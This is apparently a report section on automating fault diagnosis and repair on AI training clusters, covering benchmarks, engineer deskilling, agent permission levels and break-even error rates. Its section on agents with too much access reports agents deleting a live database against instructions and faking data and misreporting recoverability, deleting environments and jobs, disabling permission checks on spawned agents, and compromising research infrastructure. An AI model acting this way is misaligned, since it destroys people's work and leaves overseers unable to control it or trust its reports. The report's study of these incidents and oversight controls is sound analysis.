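Jiang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a benchmark of 120 past incidents from 11 widely used distributed systems, including ZooKeeper, which helps groups of machines coordinate, and Ray, which spreads Python programs over many machines. The agent gets an incident report, any attached logs or stack traces, and the code from before the fix. It must name the blocks of code that caused the failure. Three people independently labelled the correct blocks for each incident and then agreed on a final answer.

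The main scores are

coverage = faulty blocks the agent found / all faulty blocks

precision = faulty blocks among those it named / all blocks it named

Astra had the highest coverage, at 72.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 71.8%. Astra's precision was only 46%, so more than half of the blocks it named were not among the labelled causes. An engineer would often have to check several blocks, but that is far better than searching millions of lines of code. Some of the apparent mistakes were reasonable. Jiang and colleagues examined 20 diagnoses in which an older model had missed every labelled block, and found that four explained the failure correctly but blamed a different point in the chain of events.

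The results depended heavily on what the incident report contained. When the report named the exact function at fault, the best agent reached about 95% coverage. In the 42 incidents where the report named none of the faulty code and included no stack trace, the best agent reached 65.6%. Those incidents are closer to a hang or a slowdown on a training cluster, where the symptom usually appears far from the cause.

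Jiang and colleagues describe the typical failure as tunnel vision, in which an agent finds a plausible explanation near the first thing it reads and then keeps adding detail to it. Of the 124 runs that they could analyse, only 26 ended with the agent blaming files other than the first two source files it had opened. One ZooKeeper report heavily emphasised voting between machines, so agents tended to search only the folder for voting code, but the bug was in the folder above it. In another incident, every agent opened the right log early on. Those that searched it for the word "Exception" found the decisive error, while those that searched for messages about elections found temporary errors instead.

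A lab can counter this by telling each of 20 copies of an agent to assume a different cause, but it still has to decide which of the 20 answers to believe. Agents often can't quickly check a diagnosis, and they sometimes give up on testing because they try to reproduce the entire incident instead of a small part.

Repeated attempts at the same incident also sometimes gave different answers. Astra's coverage varied substantially between attempts on 14 of the 120 incidents. For GPT-5.5, the share of incidents with substantial variation was 19% overall and 29% on the reports with the fewest clues. An engineer could at least treat disagreement between attempts as a sign that a diagnosis is uncertain.

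The models may have seen some of these public bugs during training. Jiang and colleagues removed later changes from the code's history and discarded attempts in which the agent mentioned the original issue number. They also gave the model only the reports for 66 incidents. It found 21% of the faulty functions, compared with 47% when it could read the code, so memory probably explains only part of the results.

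The benchmark leaves out much of what makes large training runs difficult. Every incident has a known fix in the code, usually a short one, and none requires the agent to find a defective chip. Jiang and colleagues also kept only incidents that somebody could diagnose from the report and its attachments, so the benchmark excludes faults for which nobody had collected the right measurement.

### Right answers with incomplete explanations

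*Beyond Fault Localization* examines how agents reached their answers in 5,000 attempts to diagnose microservice failures, covering 500 incidents and ten combinations of agent software and model. Depending on the combination, agents named the faulty service correctly in 42.6% to 90.0% of cases. The highest score came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's most capable model even at the time.

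Finding the faulty service was easier than explaining how the fault had spread. *Beyond Fault Localization* gives the agents' account of the links between services a score from 0 to 1, deducting for both missing and invented links. Even among correct diagnoses, no combination averaged more than 0.67. This may not matter for a crashed web service, because restarting the right service often solves the problem. But an engineer deciding whether to discard a day's progress on a training run also needs to know when the fault began and what it damaged.

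Longer chains of cause and effect made diagnosis harder for the weaker of the two models. Using one general-purpose agent, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus correctly diagnosed 85.5% of cases when the fault was two steps from the symptom, but only 57.1% when it was five steps away. Sonnet's accuracy showed no such decline with the same agent software. This suggests that better models can overcome at least the difficulty of longer chains, which supports the view that automation will come early.

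General-purpose agents also beat all five agents built for this kind of diagnosis. With Qwen as the model, the best specialised agent reached 53.4%, while an adapted version of Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, reached 79.6%. So a lab may not need to build a separate diagnosis system to benefit from each new model, although its agent will still need access to the cluster's measurements.

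Some of the common mistakes would be serious on a training cluster. In 86% of its failed attempts, Sonnet misread which side of a connection a measurement described. This can make a component affected by a fault look like the source, and synchronous training produces many such affected components. In 30% of its failures, Sonnet treated silence or missing data as a sign of health. An agent that makes this mistake could easily overlook a GPU that has stopped reporting.

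Failed attempts also tended to take more steps than successful ones, so giving an agent more time doesn't necessarily help. The lab could call a person when an investigation runs unusually long.

The faults in this study were deliberately injected into TrainTicket, a demonstration application for booking train tickets. Its services do different jobs and call one another in a known pattern. A training cluster has thousands of machines doing nearly the same job, so comparing a machine with its healthy peers is more useful, but there are also far more places where a fault could be.

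### Meta's incident agent

Meta has used an investigation agent on real incidents in its recommendation systems. Meta's *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, reports that the agent has handled more than 1,000 incidents. The agent combines measurements over time with records of software releases, configuration changes and infrastructure health. Meta says the agent cut by 60% the time between detecting an incident and limiting its effects, and that it matches senior on-call engineers about 80% of the time.

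The summary doesn't define a match, and agreeing with an engineer isn't the same as being right. Suppose the engineers are right in 90% of incidents and the agent agrees with them in 80%. The agent could then be right in anywhere from 70% of incidents, if it repeats all of the engineers' errors, to 90%, if it finds the right answer whenever they are wrong.

Meta's motivating example is a configuration change in December 2024 that took more than 50 engineers 28 hours to recover from. An agent that reads the record of recent changes has a good chance of diagnosing such faults. It would have less evidence to work with if a chip began to miscalculate and nobody had changed anything.

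Meta's summary gives no results for training clusters. Microsoft's SIGMA agents did work on data from one, but Microsoft described only two selected successes.

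## What happens to the engineers' skill when routine faults are handled for them?

Engineers who stop handling routine faults will probably get worse at diagnosing rare ones, although nobody appears to have measured this on a training cluster. The evidence comes from pilots, programmers and doctors, and it is mixed. A loss of skill would delay automation only if a person has to take over when an agent fails.

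### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the problem, is mainly about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator took over when something went wrong. Designers often wanted to remove the operator because they considered people unreliable, but they still left the operator every task they couldn't work out how to automate. The job became an arbitrary collection of tasks that hadn't been chosen to suit people's strengths.

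Automation also removed the practice that had kept operators skilled. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through use and feedback. An operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost the skill he once had, but he has to take over when the plant is behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

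An operator who isn't controlling the plant also knows less about its current state. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone stepping in during an emergency can't do.

The operator's other remaining job was to watch the computer. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. The operator was also supposed to judge whether the computer was working properly, though the company had installed it because it controlled the process better than the operator did.

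### Pilots who lost track of where they were

Aviation offers a partial test of these claims. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues studied 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they counted significant deviations from speed, altitude or course at different levels of automation.

The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft had held up reasonably well, better than Bainbridge's argument would lead one to expect. Their thinking skills were weaker. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep such skills only if they stay engaged in supervising the automation.

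The sample was small, but the result is relevant because an infrastructure engineer's work is nearly all thinking. It is easy to remember how to type the command that removes a node, but keeping track of which machines, code versions and settings a run has used is more like navigating without a map.

### Three faults a month

Suppose an engineer handles 100 faults a month. Of these, 97 are routine and take 15 minutes each, and three are unusual and take eight hours each. Scripts and agents then take over the routine ones.

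| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faults she handles | 100 | 3 |
| Unusual faults among them | 3 | 3 |
| Hours of fault work | 48 | 24 |
| Average time between faults | 7 hours | 10 days |

Meta's Llama 3 run was already close to this, with three interruptions in 54 days that needed significant manual intervention.

The engineer sees as many unusual faults as before and still spends half as much time on faults, so the 97% fall in the count overstates her loss of practice. How much the loss matters depends on what she was learning from the routine faults. She learns almost nothing from restarting a job for the ninetieth time, but checking a GPU against its neighbours 97 times a month shows her what healthy measurements look like. Her practice could shrink further if four engineers share the three remaining faults each month, since each would then get one about every 40 days. If agents then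 learn to solve two of the three, each engineer would get one every four months. People who answer researchers' questions may be losing practice too, since OpenAI's researchers now use human support less.

An engineer also knows less about the cluster's current state when routine faults are handled for her. One ByteDance job went through 28 runs in ten days, and an engineer who didn't handle those restarts has to work out what changed. An employee quoted by Anthropic says of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If an engineer needs half an hour to catch up while 16,384 GPUs wait, the lab loses about 8,200 GPU-hours before she has tested anything.

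Monitoring gets harder partly because automation can hide a developing failure. Bainbridge warned that a control system may compensate for a fault until the trend is beyond control. On a cluster, poor cooling might slowly damage one row of racks while scripts keep replacing the failed machines. Goodput would stay high until the spares ran out. An alarm on evictions per row would catch this, but only if an engineer had anticipated the problem and set one up.

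Faults are easier to handle in a cluster than in an aircraft in one respect, because engineers can stop the cluster. Idle time is expensive, but the training state is safe in a checkpoint while the engineer thinks. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Silent data corruption is the exception, because nobody knows there is a reason to stop.

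### What AI assistance does to learning

The most relevant experiment on programmers is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) by Shen and Tamkin, who did the work at Anthropic. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could ask for help from a GPT-4o assistant capable of writing the complete solution. All the developers then took a quiz without AI.

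The group that used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The published gap is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

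Results varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who repeatedly had it find or check their errors averaged 24% and were the slowest. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. The groups were tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the approach may not have caused the difference.

This trial measured whether people learned something new, not whether they lost a skill they already had. It applies best to new engineers, and to experienced ones who are learning a new generation of chips with an agent's help. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and experienced participants also scored lower with AI. But the quiz came right after a coding session of at most 35 minutes, and debugging a small program is much simpler than diagnosing a cluster. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning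 more than a chat assistant does, because users have to think less about what to ask.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a larger trial that found a similar pattern in maths. The paper reports that, among about a thousand high-school students, a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%.

### Doctors who worked with and without AI

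A study of colonoscopy comes closer to measuring the loss of an existing skill. Budzyń and colleagues (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas, which can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the next three months, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

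The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not have fully accounted for. Zhou also points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used such software. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% afterwards. The change was not significant, but the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues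 that also found no decline, although it covered a single centre and some of the software's developers took part.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were using the software in other examinations during the same months, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the clinical evidence and concludes that it doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

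Unlike diagnosing a cluster, spotting a polyp is a quick visual task. The doctors also got far more practice than the engineer in the example, each doing about 34 examinations without the software in the three months after it arrived. If their skill did fall, it was probably because the software changed how they paid attention. An engineer could lose skill for that reason as well as from having too few cases.

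### Drills, simulators and manual duty

*Fault drills* are the most direct remedy. An engineer breaks part of a small job, and a colleague has to find the fault without an agent's help. The drills need little compute, but ten two-hour drills a month would take up 20 of the 24 hours that automation saved the engineer in the example. Drills also show who can still diagnose a fault unaided, which a lab's record of quick recoveries might hide. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), which follows 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI and differ in the skill they have acquired.

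Simulators let engineers practise on recorded incidents or simulated faults without tying up a cluster. Bainbridge noted that a simple simulator can teach the basics, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses, and thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions when their job was to supply intelligence. Drills that only test whether engineers follow the runbook have the same weakness.

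*Rotating manual duty* comes from her suggestion that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If a script fixes a fault in 3 minutes and an engineer needs 15, handling ten faults by hand uses two extra hours of cluster time. That is about 33,000 GPU-hours on 16,384 GPUs but only about 1,000 on a 512-GPU job, so it makes sense for a lab to do this on small jobs. However, engineers won't see the faults that appear only at full scale. The Polish doctors effectively had such a rotation, since they used the software on some days and not on others, and they may have lost skill anyway.

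Agents that explain their reasoning can help an engineer catch up. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes AI Operator, an agent that responds to alerts in Google's production systems. It displays each step of its investigation, and engineers can comment or redirect it. If it can't find the root cause, it passes the incident to a person with a record of everything it has tried.

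Reading an explanation doesn't give an engineer practice. Bainbridge suspected that people might learn little from information presented so well that they don't have to think about it. She also argued that if an operator has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even when that is less efficient. An agent that tests 50 possible explanations for a fault in parallel would have to slow down or leave most of its work unchecked.

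It may be better to have the engineer make a diagnosis first and the agent criticise it. In a trial reviewed in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures. Communication is a very different skill, but a lab could try the same arrangement in its drills. It would also have to check that the drills work, because standard remedies such as training and procedures can make a problem worse, as Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, which extends Bainbridge's idea to these remedies.

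### Must the fallback be a person?

Supporters of the late view argue that agents will keep meeting faults they can't diagnose, and that people will have to take over when they do. They expect people to keep doing the last few per cent of the work long after agents have taken the rest, and they argue that keeping those people's skills up costs more as automation improves. Google's agent still hands over to a person. People also check the reference diagnoses that Google uses to score its agents, and engineers who have lost their skill may not recognise a plausible wrong answer.

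Supporters of the early view reply that another agent can be the fallback once it is more reliable than an unpractised human. Suppose a practised engineer can diagnose 60% of hard faults within a day and an agent 50%. If lack of practice lowers the engineer's rate to 45%, the agent becomes the better choice without having improved. Papapanagiotou and colleagues partly support this position. They call attempts to artificially preserve manual intervention skills "counterproductive" and want engineers to design safety limits for agents instead.

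But these overall rates can be misleading, because the fallback gets only the faults the first agent failed to diagnose. Another copy of the same model is likely to fail on many of them too. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra's results varied substantially between attempts on only 14 of 120 incidents. The engineer might therefore solve 30% of the remaining faults and the second copy only 10%, even though the agent has the higher overall rate. A different model, or one with access to new measurements, would be a better fallback than a copy.

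The engineer can also use an agent to read logs and run tests, so the lab should compare the agent alone with the engineer and agent together. It could test both on the same past incidents, using only ones its main agent had failed to solve. If the engineer no longer improves the result, keeping her in practice for emergencies has little value, although the lab would still have to decide whether to let the agent act on a live run.

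Loss of skill is a weak argument for late automation on its own, because it also lowers the standard an agent has to meet. The risk is greatest when agents handle enough faults to deprive engineers of practice but can't yet handle the rest. New hardware offers some protection because it fails often at first. Microsoft's early-life cluster initially had 5.5 disruptions a day, which would give engineers plenty of practice if the lab didn't leave those to agents as well.

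## Would a lab let an agent control its largest run?

A lab would probably let an agent restart its largest training run well before it let the agent change how the run works. The lab has to consider whether the agent can do the work, how much damage a mistake could do, and whether anyone could undo it. Operators of large computer systems already let agents investigate failures alone, and some let them carry out small fixes. No lab appears to have said publicly that an agent may reconfigure its largest training run without a person's approval.

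### Levels of permission

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the five levels Google uses to grade how much its agents may do without a person. At L0, people do everything. At L1, software monitors the system and investigates, but a person chooses the fix and carries it out. At L2, the agent can carry out a fix once a person approves it. At L3, it acts alone in specific, well-defined situations. At L4, it manages a whole incident, including trying something else if its first fix fails.

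A lab would also need to set a level for each kind of action, because some mistakes on a training run are much easier to undo than others.

| The agent may | Cost of a mistake | Can the lab undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs and measurements | Very little | The run hasn't changed |
| Propose a fix | An engineer's time, or more if the engineer approves a bad fix | Yes, until someone approves it |
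| Remove a machine and restart the job | Usually minutes | Yes, from the last checkpoint |
| Roll the run back | Often hours of training | Yes, if the newer checkpoints still exist |
| Change the run's code or configuration | Minutes to weeks | Only back to a checkpoint from before the change |
| Delete checkpoints or data | Up to the whole run | Only from a backup |

Checkpoints make most of these actions reversible, but the lab still loses training time. Suppose an agent changes a setting in a way that makes the model learn slightly worse, and nobody notices for two weeks. The lab can return to the last checkpoint from before the change, but it has to repeat two weeks of training. If nobody ever notices, the lab releases a worse model than it could have trained.

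A lab also can't keep every checkpoint. ByteDance's software saves one after every step, so the lab has to delete old ones constantly. This is a dull chore that a lab could easily hand to an agent. But if the agent deletes the last checkpoint from before a fault, the lab can no longer undo that fault.

The same action can be safe at one moment and risky at another. Google gives the example of diverting traffic away from one group of machines, which is usually harmless but risky when the rest of the region is busy. On a training cluster, removing six suspect machines does little harm if six spares are ready, but could stop the run if there are none.

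### The break-even error rate

A simple calculation shows how reliable an agent has to be before letting it act alone is worthwhile. The inputs are illustrative and don't come from any lab.

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each costs $200,000 an hour. Suppose an agent that acts immediately saves 20 minutes per incident compared with waiting for an engineer, which is worth about $67,000. Suppose also that a wrong action costs 12 hours, or $2.4 million. The agent is worth using if

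error rate × cost of a wrong action < saving per incident

The break-even error rate is therefore $67,000 / $2.4 million, or 2.8%, which is one incident in 36. (It is 2.7% if the agent's wrong actions also fail to save the 20 minutes.)

How the saving compares with the loss depends only on the two lengths of time, because doubling the number of accelerators or their price doubles both the saving and the loss.

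| A wrong action costs | 5 minutes saved | 20 minutes saved | 2 hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8.3% | 33% | Any error rate |
| 12 hours | 0.7% | 2.8% | 17% |
| 3 days | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| 2 weeks | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A lab has reason to demand a more reliable agent for a flagship run if mistakes there take longer to notice and fix, but not simply because the run is larger. A lab also has only one flagship run at a time, so it can't count on good and bad luck averaging out, and it may want the agent's error rate to be well below the break-even rate.

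The agent's break-even error rate also depends on two other inputs. It rises to 3.8% of incidents if an engineer would make an equally damaging mistake in 1% of them. It falls to about 0.2% if the cluster uses elastic training and 11 of 12 copies of the model keep running while one waits for repair, because the agent then saves only a twelfth as much.

Current agents misdiagnose faults far more than 2.8% of the time. GPT-6 Astra failed on about 22% of OpenAI's research bugs. Meta's incident agent for its recommendation systems names the correct root cause in its first hypothesis only about 40% of the time. If an agent acted on that first hypothesis, saving 20 minutes each time but being wrong in 60% of incidents, it would save time overall only if a wrong action lost less than 33 minutes. Removing the wrong machine usually loses less than that, but a bad configuration change may lose far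 more. The same agent could therefore be good enough to remove machines but not nearly good enough to change configurations.

A lab can get most of the benefit by giving the agent only the safer permissions. Suppose 90 of every 100 incidents need only a restart or the removal of a machine, the agent is wrong in 20% of those, and each wrong action wastes 10 minutes. Letting the agent handle the 90 alone saves 30 hours of waiting for engineers and loses 3 hours to mistakes. If the other ten incidents wait for an engineer, the run loses another 3 hours and 20 minutes compared with using an agent that never made mistakes. The agent would add less than this because fixed scripts already handle many of the 90. But even a difficult diagnosis can end in a simple action. Meta's engineers sometimes needed days to find the machines behind numerical failures, but removing those machines was presumably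 easy.

### When agents had too much access

Several published accidents involved an agent that could do more than somebody had intended.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) reports that the agent had explicit instructions not to alter any code, and that it made up data that hid the error. The entry, which is partly AI-generated, describes the data loss as permanent. But Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand, after the agent had told him that a rollback would not work. Replit's chief executive said that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company began automatically separating development databases from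 live ones. Before then, an agent could ignore an instruction and reach the live data. The agent was wrong about whether the damage was reversible, so a lab shouldn't rely on an agent's own account when deciding whether to abandon part of a run.

The facts of the second case are disputed. In December 2025, a system that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use was interrupted for 13 hours, according to Reuters' *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* adds that the newspaper had four sources for this, and that employees described a second incident involving another of Amazon's AI tools.

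Amazon's *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* blames the interruption on user error. Amazon says someone had misconfigured a role, which is a set of access rights, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also says that the interruption was brief and affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, that no customer contacted the company about it, and that the claim of a second incident is "entirely false".

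The two sides agree that the access rights were wrong. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* says Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but the engineer in this case had broader permissions. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems. A lab that relies on approvals would have to make sure an agent can't bypass them by inheriting an engineer's access.

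Anthropic has had accidents closer to a training cluster. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and jobs on the cluster were deleted. The company's automated monitoring didn't cover that employee's use of AI. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* (hugobowne) reports that when someone asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to end one evaluation, it took down every user's evaluations, despite a warning to be careful.

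Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. It says reckless actions have become rarer but tend to have more dramatic consequences. In the break-even calculation, a better model would then have a lower error rate but a higher loss per error. If errors were half as frequent but each did three times as much damage, the lab would lose 50% more to them.

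A wrong action can also affect far more than one run. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with significant additional restrictions, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. A calculation for a single run leaves out the losses to other projects that share the service.

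### People cause large losses too

In Meta's worst recent example, a single configuration change in December 2024 caused a routing error in all of the company's regions. As far as Meta's account shows, no agent was involved. Recovery took more than 50 engineers 28 hours, and follow-up repairs took several more days. Meta halted its machine-learning training to prevent further damage. It doesn't say for how long, but 28 idle hours on the illustrative cluster would cost $5.6 million, more than twice the cost of the wrong action in the break-even case.

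Engineers tried to roll the change back, normally the safe option, but the rollback failed because the routing had already become inconsistent across the network. They also switched off the automatic repair systems in case those made things worse. Limiting an agent to reversible changes may therefore not be enough, because a change can stop being reversible once other parts of the system have reacted to it.

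Engineers make serious mistakes, so it would be unfair to require that an agent make none. But people make changes one at a time. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an agent's mistakes can spread further and faster than a human operator's.

### What waiting for a person costs

The cost of idle chips is the main pressure to give agents more control. A run on 100,000 GPUs would fail 80 times a day, or once every 18 minutes, at the failure rate Salpekar and colleagues estimate. If every failure stopped the whole run for 20 minutes while an engineer approved a fix, the cluster would train for less than half the time. At that scale, software has to handle nearly all failures without human approval.

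If scripts dealt with 76 of the 80, the run would still lose 80 minutes a day to the other four, at a cost of about $267,000. Over a 90-day run, that adds up to $24 million and five days of delay. A lab in a close race with its rivals would care about losing five days, but it would care more about losing two weeks to one bad change that nobody noticed.

A lab could also save time more cheaply by having an engineer watch the run around the clock. That engineer might approve a fix in 2 minutes instead of 20. Covering every shift takes about five engineers, who would cost $2.5 million a year even at $500,000 each, roughly the cost of one wrong action in the illustrative case. An agent that acts alone would then save only 2 minutes per incident, and its break-even error rate would fall to 0.3%.

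This works only if the engineer can check the agent's proposal quickly. Meta points out that an agent that names the right cause within 10 minutes saves no time if the engineer needs another 20 to check it. Meta's engineers learned to ignore an early version of the agent because it made confident recommendations on incomplete evidence. Meta then required the agent to link every conclusion to a specific query and its result, and says this transformed adoption.

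The price of idle chips can also overstate what a restriction costs, because a lab can often use the chips for something else. In August 2026, OpenAI required its Astra model to run in a more secure environment. In the following week, the GPU allocation for models of that class fell by 59%, but the allocation for other models rose by enough to offset about 85% of the fall. A lab can't reassign chips like this during a 20-minute stop, but it can if it keeps agents away from certain work for weeks.

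### Earning trust on smaller runs

A lab can test an agent by first giving it control of small jobs. To be 95% confident that the agent makes a costly mistake in less than 2.8% of incidents, the lab would need to see it handle about 107 in a row without one. If failures increase in proportion to the number of GPUs, a hundred jobs of 512 GPUs each would together fail about once an hour at the rate Meta saw with Llama 3. The lab would see 107 incidents in less than five days.

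For a permission where a mistake could set the run back two weeks, the break-even rate is 0.1%, and the lab would need about 3,000 incidents without such a mistake. The same hundred jobs would take about four months to produce that many incidents, and by then the lab might have replaced the model with a newer one and have to repeat much of the test. Small jobs also don't have all the faults of a large one, so a perfect record on 512 GPUs is weaker evidence than an equally long record on a large job.

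A short trial can miss a model's worst behaviour, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. The company kept the first usable version out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while staff tested it. They found no reason to delay further, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use. Anthropic says the trial didn't put enough pressure on the model in long sessions, and an agent looking after a training run would have to work for weeks.

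### What labs and operators allow today

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) says the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. But in April, Anthropic urged outside users of Mythos Preview not to deploy the model where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse. An unnoticed change to a flagship run seems capable of doing such damage.

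*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) reports that OpenAI's research team used the company's coding agent to monitor and debug the training run for a new model. In September, OpenAI still said that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It hasn't said whether an agent may restart a large run without asking.

Operators of other large systems have been more specific. Google's AI Operator fixes minor incidents on its own but needs a person's approval for critical operations. It can't run commands on the infrastructure directly. A separate control system first does a dry run, which predicts an action's effects without carrying it out, and checks that the action relates to an open incident. If conditions look unusual, the control system sends the request to a person, even if the agent could normally act alone. Engineers can also pause everything the agents are doing with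 a "red button".

Meta's agent mostly suggests causes and leaves the decision to the engineer. The company is starting to let it take low-risk, reversible actions, but only during business hours and under human supervision. This is cautious, since an agent would save the most time in the middle of the night.

The Amazon team that runs the service behind Kiro, an AI agent, uses the agent to investigate the team's own alarms about 250 times in a typical month. Somarouthu, in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, says that almost 97% of the agent's actions only read information. The access system gives unattended sessions read-only rights and refuses any request for administrator rights. The agent can draft a code fix, which a person must review, but only people may close a ticket or change its severity. In one week, the team told the agent to stop asking permission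 to draft code reviews and told it never to close tickets. Somarouthu concludes that every action needs its own rule.

These systems run web services, so they are an imperfect guide to training. Some mistakes are easier to undo in training, because an entire run can be restored from a checkpoint and a web service has no equivalent. But a web service can often move its users to another region while engineers repair the fault, whereas a lab's largest run has no other cluster to move to.

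Requiring a person to approve planned changes to a flagship run delays training very little, because the run can continue while an engineer reads the proposal. Such changes are also fairly rare. Meta stopped its Llama 3 run for planned changes only 47 times in 54 days. Waiting for approval holds up training only when the run has already stopped and can't continue without a new configuration, for example because the loss keeps diverging. An engineer would also most want to check the agent's reasoning in those cases.

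## What does the answer change in forecasts of automated AI research?

Automating infrastructure engineering early would give a lab a one-time increase in useful computing, to perhaps 1.6 times as much, and would shorten its projects only a little. Automating it late could matter much more. If infrastructure were a fifth of a project and stayed at today's speed, making everything else ten times faster would make the whole project less than four times faster. Models that treat research labour as a single input can't show this difference.

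### A one-off gain in computing

Forecasters often combine the inputs to a new AI model into one number, effective compute, which is the amount of computation in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Infrastructure engineers mainly raise the amount of computation. Suppose agents raise MFU from 40% to 60% and goodput from 90% to 97%. The gain is

(60 / 40) × (97 / 90) = 1.62

The lab gets 1.62 times as much useful computation from the same chips. It can't repeat this gain indefinitely, because neither measure can go above 100%, and even a perfect run would produce only 2.8 times the original output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about kernels, which can at most double in efficiency if they now run at 50%.

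A gain of 1.62 times is worth a little over two months of growth in effective compute at recent rates. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the computation used in training runs has grown four to five times a year, and that pretraining algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Multiplying 4.5 by three gives growth in effective compute of about 13.5 times a year.

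Two months hardly changes a forecast, but the money matters to a lab. On 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each, the gain equals renting another 62,000, which would cost about $270 million over a 90-day run.

Agents can improve training efficiency again with each new generation of chips. Suppose MFU on a new chip starts at 20% and climbs steadily to 40% over a year, for an average of 30%. If agents get it to 40% in three months, the average is 37.5%, and the lab trains on 25% more tokens that year. On the next chip, the lab can again train on 25% more tokens than it would have without agents, but the two gains don't multiply.

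More efficient algorithms have no such limit, because they reduce the arithmetic a model requires, so they can save far more computation than any improvement in MFU could. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700.

A lab still needs infrastructure engineering to get the full benefit of a better algorithm. Suppose a new model design needs half as much arithmetic but lowers MFU from 40% to 30%. Training is then 1.5 times as fast instead of twice as fast, until someone raises MFU again. A forecast in which algorithms keep improving threefold a year therefore assumes that engineers or agents keep making new designs run efficiently.

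Which jobs become more efficient also matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its R&D compute on final training runs in 2024 and the rest on experiments. If only the final runs had become 1.62 times as efficient and stayed the same size, OpenAI would have had about 4% more compute for experiments. Faster kernels that also worked in experiments would have helped far more.

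### When everything else speeds up

Infrastructure also affects how long it takes to produce a new model. What counts here is the critical path, the chain of tasks whose total duration sets how soon a project can finish. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the effect of speeding up only part of that chain:

total speed-up = 1 / (share of other work / its speed-up + share of infrastructure / its speed-up)

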